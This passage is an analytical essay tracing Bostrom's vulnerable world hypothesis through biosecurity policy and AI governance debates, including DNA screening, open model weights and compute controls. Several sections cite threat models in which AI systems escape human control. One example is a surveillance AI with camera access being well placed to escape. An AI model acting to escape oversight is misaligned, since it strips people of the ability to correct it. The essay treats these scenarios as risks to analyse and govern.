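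Bostrom and Esvelt also share a complaint about scientific culture. Bostrom writes that, by its ethos, "every ball must be extracted from the urn as quickly as possible" and shown to everyone. Esvelt thinks science errs on the side of spreading all information, and he deliberately left the citations out of one paragraph to avoid directing readers to dangerous material. Scientists now hide their plans for fear that a rival will publish first, so safety discussions usually begin after the hazardous result is out. Esvelt goes further than Bostrom in proposing a remedy, which is to have experts review certain planned experiments in confidence so that they can suggest a safer way of getting the same benefit.

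Work on differential technology development has a similar history. The forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, which announced the paper by Sandbrink, Sandberg and their co-authors, credits the idea to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This work does draw on Bostrom, but on an idea he published long before the urn metaphor.

### Watching for pathogens instead of people

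Esvelt's fullest account of the danger, *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, has the same structure as Bostrom's but does not cite him. Esvelt expects that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people will have access to the information they would need to start a pandemic alone. He sorts potential attackers by whether they can be deterred. Powerful states and rogue states can be, "extremists", who want to coerce somebody, can be to some extent, and "zealots", who want mass death for its own sake, cannot. The zealots are equivalent to Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual". Esvelt estimates that there are more than 1,000 of them, most incapable of original research. Gopal and colleagues cite an article by Phil Torres on "omnicidal agents" when they discuss who might release such a pathogen.

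Esvelt estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates have the relevant laboratory skills. At Bostrom's rate of one person in a million, there would be only a 3 per cent chance that any of them belonged to the residual. This assumes that destructive people are no more likely than others to become biologists. Esvelt doubts that, because the sect Aum Shinrikyo had a graduate-trained virologist among its members and because he expects a modern counterpart of the Unabomber to seek the training. One case is thin evidence, but it would be surprising if the 3 per cent figure were right.

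Esvelt and Bostrom disagree about remedies. Instead of universal surveillance, Esvelt would delay the danger through a treaty against the riskiest experiments, liability for catastrophic accidents and controls on synthetic DNA. Meanwhile, governments would monitor genetic material for anything spreading exponentially, give essential workers reliable respirators, and install lights that kill airborne germs but appear harmless to people. He believes this could protect nations even against deliberate releases, for a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets.

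If he is right, the most plausible real candidate for a black ball would become a grey ball without mass surveillance. His plan covers only biology, though. It would have to be in place before an attack, and it depends on equipment that most countries have not bought. Bostrom also recommends outbreak monitoring and air filtration among his partial measures, so the two disagree largely about how much such measures could achieve.

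### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* about mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses. They feared mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. Esvelt was one of the 38, as was Thomas Inglesby, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on his paper. But the group argued from immunology and ecology and did not use the black-ball image, so their warning is another parallel to Bostrom's hypothesis.

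The image partly fits mirror bacteria, which could do enormous harm without anyone intending it if they escaped and spread, as in Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability. But scientists identified this risk beforehand, and at least one of them, Kate Adamala, had worked towards a mirror cell before changing her mind. If a laboratory now went ahead because it feared a rival would get there first, a resulting disaster would be Type-2a.

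The episode gives some support to Ćirković's hope that experts can identify a black ball before it is drawn. It helps that the work would be slow and expensive, so a few funders and laboratories could stop it. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a reason to treat such forecasts with caution, because it argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Building a living cell depends on slow experiments, though, and the paper argues that AI would speed up such research less.

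### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories that use synthetic DNA order it from a company. In screening, the company compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Bostrom proposes a stricter measure, which is to confine synthesis to a few monitored providers.

The United States Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders in October 2010, well before Bostrom's paper. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, published the second version of its own protocol in 2017. Even so, Esvelt reported in 2018 that about 20 per cent of the market went unscreened.

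Governments have since moved towards firmer rules, unevenly:

- **United States.** The health department revised its guidance in 2023. A White House framework of 2024 then told federally funded researchers to buy only from providers that screen. In May 2025 an executive order called for a revised or new framework within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one.
- **United Kingdom.** The government published screening guidance for providers and customers in October 2024. It is voluntary.
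- **European Union.** The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty. A proposal binds nobody until the Parliament and the member states adopt it.

At the start of 2026, therefore, none of the three had a law in force that required every provider to screen every order. None had adopted Bostrom's stricter idea either, since the rules leave the market open and regulate each sale.

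The later rules continue a policy that predates Bostrom's paper, so they parallel his proposal without necessarily deriving from it. His other partial measures also extend existing practice. He notes that American institutions handling dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of staff with access to them, and that federal agencies also vet those staff. Such controls had grown in importance since the anthrax attacks of 2001.

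Esvelt's design for universal screening is closer to another idea in Bostrom's paper, structured transparency. The system would inspect only customers' purchases. Companies would encrypt fragments of each order and send them to an international network of servers, which would compare them with an encrypted list. Customers' trade secrets would be hidden from the network, and the experts who compiled the list would not see one another's additions.

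By 2022 Esvelt was claiming that secure, universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut in the number of capable attackers would lower Type-1 risk by one to two thirds, by the same reasoning that gave 5 or 10 per cent for halving the residual. Restricting access is the better investment even if Esvelt's figure is several times too high.

In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) discusses what people who find a flaw in a screening tool should avoid, such as publishing it before there is a fix, and calls for a reliable way to report such flaws. He uses "vulnerability" in the computer-security sense, so the word in his title is not evidence of Bostrom's influence.

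### Could an amateur do it?

Critics of Bostrom's fear about amateur biologists reply that written instructions leave out much of what a biologist knows. This tacit knowledge includes the feel for when a procedure is going wrong, and people acquire it through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made this case at length in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), arguing that even well-funded programmes had struggled because expertise is hard to transfer and easy to disrupt.

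Esvelt answers that scientists now write detailed protocols to make tacit knowledge unnecessary, and that these have broadly worked. In research he cites, a typical advance from a leading laboratory took one year to reach other laboratories, five to reach undergraduates and others with moderate skills, and 12 or 13 to become accessible to high-school students. This is good evidence that techniques become easier, but weaker evidence about what an isolated attacker could do, since students usually have teachers and working equipment, and can ask for help without arousing suspicion.

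AI might replace a human teacher. Soice and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, reported that chatbots could guide students with no life-science background through the early stages of planning an attack, and concluded that the number of people able to kill tens of millions could rise dramatically. But obtaining a plan is much easier than carrying it out. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) criticises another 2023 paper, on openly released models, for leaving out existing defences such as controls on buying materials. It also criticises that paper for not comparing the models' help with what was already on the internet, which is necessary to tell how much risk the AI adds.

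In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues report a randomized trial of 153 novices working in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is the best direct evidence for the critics, because it measures what people could do in the laboratory rather than what they could find out.

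The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI raised the share of novices who finish the tasks from 5 to 10 per cent, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the result may not apply to newer ones. The trial also did not test skilled users, who already have the tacit knowledge that novices lack and might need help with only one unfamiliar step.

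That last gap matters most for Bostrom's argument. The team in his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario already has some skill, and Esvelt is chiefly worried about trained scientists. The tacit-knowledge objection is strong against the claim that anybody could soon carry out a biological attack, but it is much weaker if the claim is only that several thousand people could.

### The price of restricting research

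Bostrom is dismissive of amateur genetic engineering, asking in a note whether its benefits amount to more than "glow-in-the-dark house plants". Restrictions on professional research are harder to defend, because the same work may yield vaccines and treatments. Bostrom acknowledges the argument that publishing dangerous results lets more people work on countermeasures. *Biosecurity Really* adds that restrictions have a strategic drawback, because a country that loses its lead in biotechnology becomes less secure.

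*The worsening divergence of biotechnology* describes some countries taking a slower, more cautious path while others seek primacy. Strict rules in one country may then move the work elsewhere. Bostrom sees the same weakness in existing pathogen controls, because without global coordination "bad actors could 'shop around'" for lax ones. He takes this as a reason for common standards, but it also gives a single government reason to doubt that its own restrictions will achieve much.

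Esvelt replies that security and progress have coexisted before. In the 1970s biologists suspended some of their own experiments on recombinant DNA, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to assess the danger, and resumed them once they had agreed on precautions. Nuclear physicists have worked under security restrictions for decades and still developed nuclear power. He also thinks early review would speed up research, because scientists would get advice before spending years on a flawed plan.

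Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for a pause that ends when the fears prove exaggerated. It is a weaker guide to research that stays dangerous, where the restriction would have to be permanent and the lost benefits would keep growing. The burden also varies greatly between measures. Esvelt calculated in 2018 that governments could halve the price of screened DNA for about $500 million a year, when the United States alone was spending some $7 billion on biodefence. Honest customers would then pay less. Nobody can put a comparable figure on a ban on a whole line of research, because the lost benefits depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

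## What did AI governance writers take from it?

Bostrom was already well known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence* when he proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, but AI plays only a small part in the 2019 paper. He lists it among the technologies that might one day make a first strike attractive, along with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and machines that build objects atom by atom. He also notes that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could be a Type-2a vulnerability. AI is also the software behind the High-tech Panopticon.

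Writers on AI governance have used ideas like Bostrom's in three ways. Some treat an AI system as a possible black ball. Others expect AI to speed up research and so lead to black balls in other fields sooner. Some also think AI might help stabilize a vulnerable world, by detecting attacks or checking that states keep their promises. A writer can hold any of these views without the others, and not everyone who holds them draws on Bostrom. Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to approach the hypothesis mainly through fears about superintelligence, because it is broader than that and interesting in its own right.

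### The race to superintelligence

Bostrom's note on the race cites a 2016 model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by skimping on precautions. The danger can rise with the number of teams, the enmity between them and, more surprisingly, how much they know about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its lead is narrow has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know its position. If the model is right, openness between rivals could make a race more dangerous unless something also restrains them.

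This version of the black ball can arise even if every team wants a good outcome, so it does not require an apocalyptic residual. It depends on three other premises: being first brings a large advantage, caution takes time, and nobody can enforce an agreement to slow down. The second is the easiest to doubt, because a developer might lose little by being careful if customers and governments refused to use unreliable systems.

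Nielsen adds that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several "power-oriented people" to start what became the leading AI companies. He compares this to folk stories in which saying a demon's true name summons it. Ambitious people learned from the warnings where to look for power, though the warnings contained no instructions for building AI and so were not the kind of information hazard that worries biologists.

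*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a danger that could remain after the race is over. If AI systems keep improving and people give them broad permissions, society will eventually enter a "state of vulnerability", in which some system has or could get enough access and ability to escape human control. A malfunction or an unintended goal could then trigger a catastrophe. Bostrom also distinguishes a dangerous condition from the event that turns it into a catastrophe, but in "easy nukes" that event is a person's decision to attack. In the playbook's scenario, no one has to intend harm, so it would help to restrict what the systems may do, but not to police individuals.

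In the *Playbook*'s mapping, only a small minority of pathways stay safe for as long as a system is in service. This does not show that safety is unlikely, because one safe pathway may be much more likely than ten unsafe ones.

### Open model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it privately.

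Discussions of releasing open-weight models often resemble Bostrom's remark that humanity cannot put a ball back in the urn. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that such models have "no undo button". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, similarly notes that if a model's risks come to light only after release, its developer can publish a safer version but cannot make people switch to it. The resemblance is poor evidence that either work borrowed from Bostrom, because anyone who knows how hard it is to remove a file from the internet could reach the same conclusion.

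*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) mentions GPT-4chan, a model trained on racist posts. People downloaded it nearly 1,500 times before the website hosting it took it down. If each downloader had a one in 1,000 chance of reposting it elsewhere, the chance that at least one would do so was 78 per cent.

AI fits the urn imperfectly, though. In Bostrom's image, the discovery is the irreversible moment, but a company that discovers that its new model is dangerous can still keep the weights to itself, or withdraw access after selling it for a month. The irreversible moment for AI is publishing the weights, which may come much later. Secrecy delays that moment only until somebody else trains an equally capable model and publishes it, and the delay may be getting shorter. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026),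 open-weight models are rapidly closing the gap with closed ones and seem already to match or surpass them in some domains.

The argument for withholding a model's weights uses most of the premises of a Type-1 vulnerability. The model must give real help with something devastating, some of the people who download it must want to do that thing, and defences must arrive too late. The argument also depends on users being able to remove the developer's safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the example of a model with the skill of an expert virologist. They accept that publishing weights has clear benefits, including for safety research. They call it irresponsible only for models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and want thorough testing before release to identify those models.

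Such testing may not settle the matter. The *Threat Actor* paper suggests that evaluations are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that later improvements can give a published model abilities that nobody saw in testing. The trial in which AI gave novices no significant help in a biology laboratory, for example, tested mid-2025 models only as they were then.

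Defenders of open release reply that more people can then look for flaws and build defences. The *International AI Safety Report* grants that outsiders can examine open models more deeply and help to correct later ones, but adds that flaws found in an open model may also expose closed models to attack. The *Threat Actor* paper reports early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers benefit more in computer security, at least in the short term. This evidence is modest, and software defenders can send out a fix overnight. A defence against a new pathogen takes far longer, so the case for withholding weights is stronger for biology than for software.

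*Beyond the Binary* objects to treating all open models alike. Among the ten most downloaded open text generators on one popular website, some are about 400 times larger than others, and a rule that suits the largest would be absurd for the smallest. The paper also warns that the lack of a widespread catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. This is slightly too strong, because the record is some evidence about the models already published, but little evidence about a later model with new abilities.

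### Kembery and the price of computing

Kembery's master's dissertation at Cambridge uses the hypothesis at more length. It opens with the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that all the plans for the atomic bomb would have failed if a few unpredictable nuclear quantities had differed by a factor of two. Kembery also cites Bostrom's related claim that governments could not have acceptably controlled nuclear weapons if the weapons had been much easier to make. He fears that AI policy assumes dangerous AI will be hard to build, as nuclear weapons are, when it may soon be easy.

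He calls the assumption "Big Compute". Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, so regulators have only a few companies to watch. They can estimate roughly what a model can do from the amount of computation used to train it. They can also count chips and withhold them, because a handful of firms control the supply. Controlling chips thus limits who can build leading models, much as controlling plutonium and enriched uranium limits who can build nuclear weapons.

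Several developments weaken this obstacle. Developers are making small models more capable, users are adding abilities to old ones, and people may learn to train models across many scattered machines. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²³ in five years, or 140 times fewer. A law that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would cover only the first model. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 13 months, so the five-year reduction could be anywhere from 25-fold to 2,500-fold. Kembery also uses a forecast that includes cheaper hardware, in which the cost of training a model of any given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a small model that Microsoft released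 in 2024 would cost around $83 to train in 2029.

In the scenario that Kembery calls a "Vulnerable World", dangerous abilities have become so easy to obtain that governments would have to regulate almost every device as powerful as a smartphone. Bostrom gives a similar reason for universal surveillance, which is that once the materials are everywhere, controlling them means watching everybody. Kembery doesn't recommend that. He would give users graded access to powerful models, and let people rent modest amounts of computing power anonymously but make them identify themselves above a threshold. He also wants clearer rules about publishing methods for defeating safeguards. In general, he would speed up where mistakes are reversible and slow down, or even pause, where they are not.

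Kembery concludes that the spread of AI is unlikely to lead to a vulnerable world of the sort that Segrè's remark suggests, because developers and the public can still choose what to build and release. Bostrom could agree that they have this choice, since his hypothesis predicts devastation only if civilization does not change course. Kembery expects something more like climate change, in which many people pursuing their own interests gradually add to a common danger. But Bostrom's definition also covers that case, as Type-2b, if the combined harm is great enough. Kembery's rejection of "easy nukes" as a picture of AI therefore does not refute the wider hypothesis.

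### An off switch

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more drastic use of chip controls. Barnett and Scher believe that superintelligence would by default escape control and probably cause human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development everywhere and stop it on demand. They expect this to lead to a worldwide halt, which might last decades while researchers learn how to make such systems safe.

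They cite Bostrom's 2019 paper on the much narrower question of how little the United States, if it won the race, would have to interfere in other countries to keep the world stable. Their example of such interference is AI-assisted surveillance. They refer readers to other work for the danger itself, so they mention the paper without endorsing it. The Off Switch still partly resembles Bostrom's idea of building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused. The big difference is that inspectors would watch data centres instead of people.

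Barnett and Scher rate four possible paths by how much of each danger they involve. The last column of the table adds the closest idea in Bostrom's paper.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in | Nearest idea in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Global governance with a capacity held in reserve |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | One dominant superpower |
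| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium | The semi-anarchic default condition |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Deterrence between states |

The ratings are judgements not based on probabilities, but the second row is a useful criticism of Bostrom's remark that one dominant superpower would satisfy the hypothesis. Barnett and Scher agree that such a power could keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. But they think that trying to become one would risk war, lasting tyranny and loss of control over the AI systems meant to secure the victory.

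*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a version of the fourth path. Countries would deter one another from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. This would address a Type-2a danger without any authority above the states. Barnett and Scher point out that the balance would be delicate, because each project would need security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage it.

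All of these plans work better while advanced AI needs thousands of specialized chips. Barnett and Scher say it is an open question how far AI could spread before an Off Switch became infeasible. They want governments to protect the chips and also secrets about more efficient training methods. If training a dangerous model ever took only a few ordinary computers, inspectors would have to look beyond data centres, and the policy would need the kind of surveillance its supporters hoped to avoid.

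### Drawing balls faster

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more concerned with what AI would help people invent than with AI as a single dangerous invention. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human total, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

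They illustrate the difficulty by compressing the last century in the same way. In that timeline, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If technology alone sped up, people would have as little time to make decisions as if they were awake for an hour and 40 minutes a day.

Their list of dangers fits Bostrom's types closely. New pathogens could let a few people kill most of humanity. A country about to acquire an effective missile defence might provoke its rival to attack first, which is another form of "safe first strike". Abundant fusion power could produce a real counterpart to "worse global warming", because waste heat alone would warm the planet by some 25 degrees if fusion output ever reached half the power of the sunlight that falls on Earth. They also describe armies of insect-sized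 drones and calculate that one for every living person would fit in a large aircraft hangar, though on the dimensions they give, the drones would nearly fill it.

Their reference list includes a 2017 talk by Bostrom but not the vulnerable world paper, so the similarity is a parallel rather than a documented influence. Their claim is also weaker than his. They expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly for many years, whereas under his hypothesis devastation becomes extremely likely.

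The argument assumes that the pace of research is the main limit on technology and that institutions adapt more slowly than laboratories. It does not require AI itself to be dangerous, because perfectly obedient systems would speed up invention just as much, and the people giving the orders would choose what to invent.

Faster invention can make the world more or less vulnerable, depending on what else speeds up. Suppose that a weapon would normally appear ten years before the defence against it, and that an attacker succeeds once every ten years on average. Civilization then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving the gap. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the gap shrinks to one year and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Now suppose that the defence was due in 20 years and the weapon in 30, leaving no gap. If AI speeds up only the weapon, it arrives in three years, and civilization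 has an 18 per cent chance of surviving the 17 years until the defence arrives.

The second case is plausible for biology, because people can design a pathogen on a computer but have to manufacture and install air filters in millions of buildings. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to start on germ-killing lights, protective equipment and pathogen monitoring as soon as possible, which is differential technological development under a tight deadline. They also expect AI to help with decisions, for example by forecasting the effects of policies, but doubt that it could make up for slow human institutions.

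### AI as the watcher

AI could also make Bostrom's remedies cheaper. Better software would refer fewer recordings to the panopticon's human officers, and might eventually replace them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI surveillance could catch bioterrorists and people plotting a coup, but could equally help a government find dissenters. They also suggest that AI might remove an old limit on tyranny: dictators have always depended on supporters who may desert them. A regime with automated police could keep a copy of one perfectly loyal model and replace its whole workforce from that copy whenever it liked. It would then no longer have to pass loyalty from one generation of officials to the next, the step that Econlib's essay on totalitarianism identified as the weak point of such states.

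The more attractive possibility is that AI could help states trust one another. Governments often refuse an inspection because it would reveal too much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that could examine both sides' secrets, report only the agreement they reached and then delete everything else. Automated systems might also enforce a treaty that neither side trusts the other to keep. If this worked, it would supply some of the global governance that Bostrom says is missing, without a world government. But each side would still have to verify that the other had not tampered with the delegates. Nielsen's "provably beneficial surveillance" faces the same difficulty within a country.

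Using AI to stabilize the world presupposes that people can already control AI. An unreliable system would protect poorly against any threat, and one with access to every camera and police drone would be unusually well placed to escape control itself. Barnett and Scher write that a victorious US project could let future superintelligent systems work out how to supervise other countries, but they doubt that such a project would get that far safely. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn more generally that some challenges will arrive before there is any trustworthy superintelligence to solve them.

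### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered a different answer in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposed "d/acc", which means accelerating technologies that favour defence over attack. The "d" can stand for "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" or "differential". He wanted to avoid both a reckless rush and a central authority that decides which technologies are good. His examples include cleaner indoor air, more secure software and tools that help people judge whether an online claim is true.

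Buterin's reason is political as well as practical. Where defence is easy, small communities can protect themselves and don't need a powerful protector. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it keep a decentralized form of government. Buterin asks which inventions would remove the need for the kind of institutions Bostrom considers, ones that could keep people safe if attack became easy.

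Nielsen finds that Buterin's d/acc overlaps considerably with Bostrom's differential development, and that neither explains how to make markets reward safety. Suppose better ventilation costs an office owner $1,000 and prevents $3,000 worth of illness, but only $500 of that benefit goes to the owner. The owner will not buy it, although everyone together would gain $2,000. Nielsen does not want to leave collective safety to altruism, because safety is often a public good of this kind and companies supply too little of it.

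Nielsen suggests that governments could apply a standard remedy in economics, taxing whatever harms other people, to AI companies. The tax would cover harms such as misinformation and bias, including harms from models the companies have published. He also raises the idea of an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, for harms that have not yet happened. The rate would be hard to set. The tax on a model with one chance in 10,000 of causing $1 trillion of damage would be $100 million. If the chance were one in a million, the tax would be $1 million, and nobody can tell the two models apart. Some models also bring large benefits to people who never pay for them, which would be a reason to subsidize them.

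The alignment problem usually means the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Nielsen thinks the more important alignment problem is how to align the institutions of a liberal society, including its markets, with differential technology development. If that succeeded, safe AI and safe biotechnology would both follow. This is an appealing way to connect the two subjects, but it makes the problem larger, and he says he is still struggling with how to solve it.

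Barnett and Scher doubt that defences could keep up with every kind of weapon. They suggest that controlling the supply of dangerous materials would make d/acc more workable, but would require much more government involvement. Buterin has moved somewhat closer to their position. In a January 2025 essay, he considered what to do if making companies liable for harm proved too weak. He preferred a kind of off switch, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission every week. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so that its controllers could do little except shut them all down, and nobody could use it to favour one country.

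### Containment or resilience

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, defends central control more openly in *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to put great power in many hands. He thinks that leaving these technologies uncontrolled risks catastrophe, but that the surveillance that might prevent it risks dystopia. He seeks a narrow path between the two through containment, which he defines as the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He proposes a far larger safety research programme, outside audits, treaties, and using the few choke points in the supply of advanced chips to gain time, among other measures.

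This is very nearly Bostrom's dilemma. Bostrom withholds judgement, but Suleyman treats both outcomes as unacceptable and insists that containment must be possible, although his own history of technology consists mostly of failures to contain it. His insistence is a reason to try containment, but it does not show that containment would succeed. His measures would give partial protection in Bostrom's sense, and choke points would not help against a technology that people could build from household materials.

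Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the starting point. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly over decades. In their view, an invention matters only once people have built products with it and organizations have changed how they work, and the two expect these stages to stay slow. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that such policies would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that concentrating AI in a few companies would create single points of failure.

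They recommend improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to prevent, absorb and recover from many kinds of harm. Much of the defence would lie outside the AI model. A request to write a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, so it makes more sense to filter fraudulent mail when it arrives than to expect the model to recognize a fraud. Defenders can also use AI, for instance to find weaknesses in software before criminals do.

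Their argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals, banks and power companies, where managers and regulators have reasons to be careful. Even very rapid progress in model capabilities would not refute it. It is much less reassuring about the apocalyptic residual, because a lone attacker does not need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. Resilience is also better suited to harms society can recover from. A bank can repay fraud victims and learn from the attack, but a society may not get a second chance after a pathogen kills a billion people.

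Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentration is harder to dismiss, and people with different expectations share it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect an explosion of new technology, also want to spread data centres across democratic countries and keep access to frontier AI open to many parties. This conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities away from the apocalyptic residual. A company can reduce the conflict by selling access to a model while keeping its weights private. Many people can then use the model and the company can still cut off abusers, but the company also decides who counts as an abuser.

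### Bostrom's later positions

Bostrom's later writing on AI governance sounds more relaxed than the 2019 paper. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes leaving the development of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to one or more companies whose shares people all over the world can buy. The companies would have stronger internal governance and protection against seizure, and would work within rules set by a government. States would add international agreements where desirable and feasible. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, but thinks it more practical than an AI version of the Manhattan Project or of CERN, the European physics laboratory, especially if time is short.

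Wide ownership might ease a race, because a country whose citizens and pension funds own part of the leading company has less to fear from its success. This addresses the incentives behind what the 2019 paper calls a Type-2a vulnerability. But a government that felt threatened enough could still seize the company or attack it, so wide ownership does not provide the reliable enforcement that Bostrom said in 2019 a general solution required. He offers it as a way to govern one technology, which is consistent with his earlier view that partial measures are a prudent place to start.

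His more surprising 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which in this case is ordinary mortality. In Bostrom's simplest model, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, but would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Development then raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

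He does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, because waiting may make the technology safer, and he uses fuller models to work out how long to wait. Under many assumptions, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. The 97 per cent figure is also based only on the interests of people who already exist. Anyone who gives weight to future generations has much more to lose from extinction and would accept far less risk to gain a few decades.

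The idea goes back to a note in the 2019 paper, where Bostrom described a "bleeding world hypothesis", on which civilization is already losing value at a significant rate, for example because people are dying of old age. He conceded that if this were true, losses from natural causes might outweigh those from new technology. About 60 million people die each year, so ordinary deaths take roughly 20 years to reach the toll he set as the threshold for the devastation of civilization. Bostrom set this consideration aside in 2019 but made it central in 2026.

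The later paper therefore changes the weight Bostrom gives to delay more than his argument about vulnerability. Neither of the later papers withdraws the claim that humanity could survive some inventions only with much stronger policing or global governance. But they make it harder to cite him in support of a long moratorium on AI, because a delay of decades does the most harm in his model of existing people's interests.

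## Has any government or international body adopted it?

There is no sign that any government or international body has adopted the vulnerable world hypothesis. Web searches on 6 December 2026 paired the paper's title with the House of Lords inquiry into extreme risks, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for government. They found no official text that cites the paper.

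These searches did not include the terms "black ball" or "urn", and they did not cover the text of the Lords report, British and American foresight reports or European Parliament studies. A wider search would produce many false matches, because to "blackball" somebody is to vote to exclude them, statistics textbooks use problems about drawing balls from urns, and disaster planners use "vulnerability" to mean how badly a hazard would affect the people exposed to it.

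### RAND's assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. They commissioned the research from a centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six dangers: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its results do not necessarily reflect the department's policy, so if the researchers had endorsed Bostrom's argument, the endorsement would have been RAND's, not the government's.

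The RAND team knew Bostrom's work well but did not cite the vulnerable world paper. Their reference list has six other items that he wrote, co-wrote or co-edited, including *Superintelligence* and the 2016 model of a race between AI developers. They use his 2002 article to explain what existential risk means, and one of the examples they take from it is a "misguided world government". They therefore present Bostrom as someone who warned about world government, and do not mention his later argument that some inventions might make much stronger global governance necessary.

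Some of the findings still resemble Bostrom's. Willis and colleagues conclude that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably rise further over the next decade, mostly because of human activities. They name four factors that affect how the risk changes: the rate and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that threaten the stability of societies, and interactions among the hazards. The first two are central to Bostrom's hypothesis, but anyone who studied nuclear weapons and AI together would probably identify them, so the resemblance doesn't show that Willis and colleagues adopted it.

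Willis and colleagues recommend much milder remedies than Bostrom does: more research, better risk assessments, plans where the evidence is good enough, and wider international dialogue. Their table of possible measures includes pausing AI development until safety protocols exist, but nothing like monitoring whole populations or creating an authority able to overrule a state.

Bostrom's older vocabulary has had more success. The Act uses the term "existential risk", but only for human extinction. His 2002 definition also covered the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and sets no numerical threshold comparable to his 15 per cent of the world's population.

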